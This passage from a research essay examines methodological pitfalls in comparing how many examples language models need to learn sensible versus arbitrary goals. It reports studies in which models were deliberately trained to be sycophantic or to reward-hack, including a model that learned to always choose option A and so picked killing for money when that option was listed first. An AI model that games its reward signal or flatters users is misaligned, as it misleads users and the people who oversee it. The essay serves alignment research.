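Published example counts can look comparable when they are not, because training settings may differ between targets. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) describes models of 7 to 20 billion parameters that the researchers deliberately made misaligned. They used about 20 examples to teach sycophancy and about 1,000 to teach reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in how a task is scored. The sycophantic models trained for 10 epochs and the reward hackers for 5, so the 50-fold difference in examples falls to 25-fold if we count every time a model saw an example. More importantly,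 the researchers chose these amounts, and either target might have needed far fewer examples, so neither ratio shows how much more natural sycophancy is. For emergent misalignment, they used two epochs and a learning rate ten times lower.

### The trouble with tuning each target separately

Tuning the learning rate separately for each target can remove the difference that the experiment is meant to measure. In kernel regression trained by gradient steps, the kernel's eigenvalues determine the loss's curvature. A target that aligns well with the top modes has a steep loss and needs few steps at a given rate. If a less aligned target gets a higher rate, as in the last row of the table of steps, the two step counts can be equal even though one target suits the model better. This affects step counts most. Example counts are affected less if every run continues until it stops improving.

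Tuning also uses information that the count leaves out. Suppose a model learns a target from 10 examples, at a learning rate someone chose using 1,000 labeled validation examples. The whole procedure used 1,010 examples. For a target with a low count, the validation set could be most of the evidence.

More attempts also give more chances of a lucky result, so a target that gets 20 attempts will tend to look easier than one that gets five. Alderete and colleagues first tuned LoRA on their test data and gained 1.0 to 1.3 points. They calculated that picking the best of several rates on the test set could produce a gain of about 1.0 point by chance alone, so they moved the search to validation data.

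A reasonable compromise is to give every target the same list of learning rates, the same number of seeds and the same amount of validation data. Askin and colleagues did something similar when they compared three ways for a model to learn from a misaligned teacher. They used the same prompts, batch size, number of steps and set of learning rates for all three, and reported the best run of each.

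As with excess description length, checking that the targets rank in the same order at every rate is also useful. If the order changes, as it did for LoRA and PiSSA, the results give little basis for calling one target more natural.

### Comparing two goals directly

The most direct test would be to train one language model on two matched goals, one built on a familiar concept and the other on an arbitrary concept of similar length, and compare how many examples it needs to learn each. No published experiment appears to have done this. Kane and colleagues did something close when they compared distress with answering in Greek and mentioning birds, but they studied behaviors rather than goals and counted trainable weights rather than examples.

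Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026), in *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, used reinforcement learning to train models on 1,266 grade-school math problems, rewritten as multiple-choice questions with the correct answer always at option A. A sensible goal, solving the problem, therefore earned the same reward as an arbitrary one, picking A. On 135 test questions with the answers in random positions, Qwen2.5-1.5B picked A 99 percent of the time and got about 26 percent right, close to guessing. A copy trained with shuffled answers got about 67 percent right. Larger Qwen2.5 models trained with the answer always at A mostly kept solving the problems.

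This experiment measures preference between two goals, not how many examples it takes to learn each one alone. Training also began with a stage in which the model answered with only a letter and no reasoning. That stage probably favored the position rule, because solving a word problem without writing anything down is hard for a small model.

The position rule could also be mistaken for a bad disposition. Mishra and colleagues asked the models to choose between earning money by killing people and earning it honestly. The Qwen2.5-1.5B model that had learned to pick A chose killing 84 percent of the time when it was option A, and never when it was option B. A test that always listed killing first would have counted this as severe misalignment. After 200 more training steps with shuffled answers, the model still chose killing 70 percent of the time when it came first. Recovery varied between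 models and seeds, so the number of steps needed to unlearn the rule is no more stable than the number needed to learn it.

*Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values* (Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths, 2023) came closer to comparing a familiar concept with an arbitrary one. Its learners used kernel methods to choose actions that would earn rewards. Each had a fixed table of similarities between 50 actions, such as "Pick up illegal items at the post office". The rewards were people's moral ratings of the actions, and the similarities came from various language models. Learners whose similarities were closer to human judgments earned more reward and took fewer immoral actions. This also held for actions they had not encountered during learning.

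As a control, Wynn and colleagues replaced the moral ratings with the number of characters in each description. Human similarity judgments were then no longer the best basis for learning. Similarities based on length helped with learning the character count but not human values. As the kernel theory predicts, each target suited a different representation.

In a separate simulation, they measured how many choices a learner needed before it reliably picked the best action. Learners whose similarities were closer to the ideal ones needed fewer choices, with rank correlations between −0.61 and −0.74. But they calculated the ideal similarities from the moral scores, so the learner with perfect similarities started with much of the information it was meant to learn. In the experiment with real human ratings, every learner made 1,000 choices, so the comparison was of rewards, not the number of choices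 needed. Unlike a language model during fine-tuning, the learners also could not change their representations.

A matched test on a language model could use the same user plans to train two goals: objecting to plans that harm a third party, and objecting to plans that meet an arbitrary condition, such as mentioning both a color and a day of the week. The two training sets would need equal shares of objections and answers of equal length, and the test plans would have to distinguish each goal from simpler rules. Researchers would need several arbitrary conditions, because any single one could be unusually easy or hard to learn. For example, a condition about spelling may be difficult only because the model reads tokens instead of letters. With ten or more conditions, researchers could see whether the count for harm falls outside the range for arbitrary goals.
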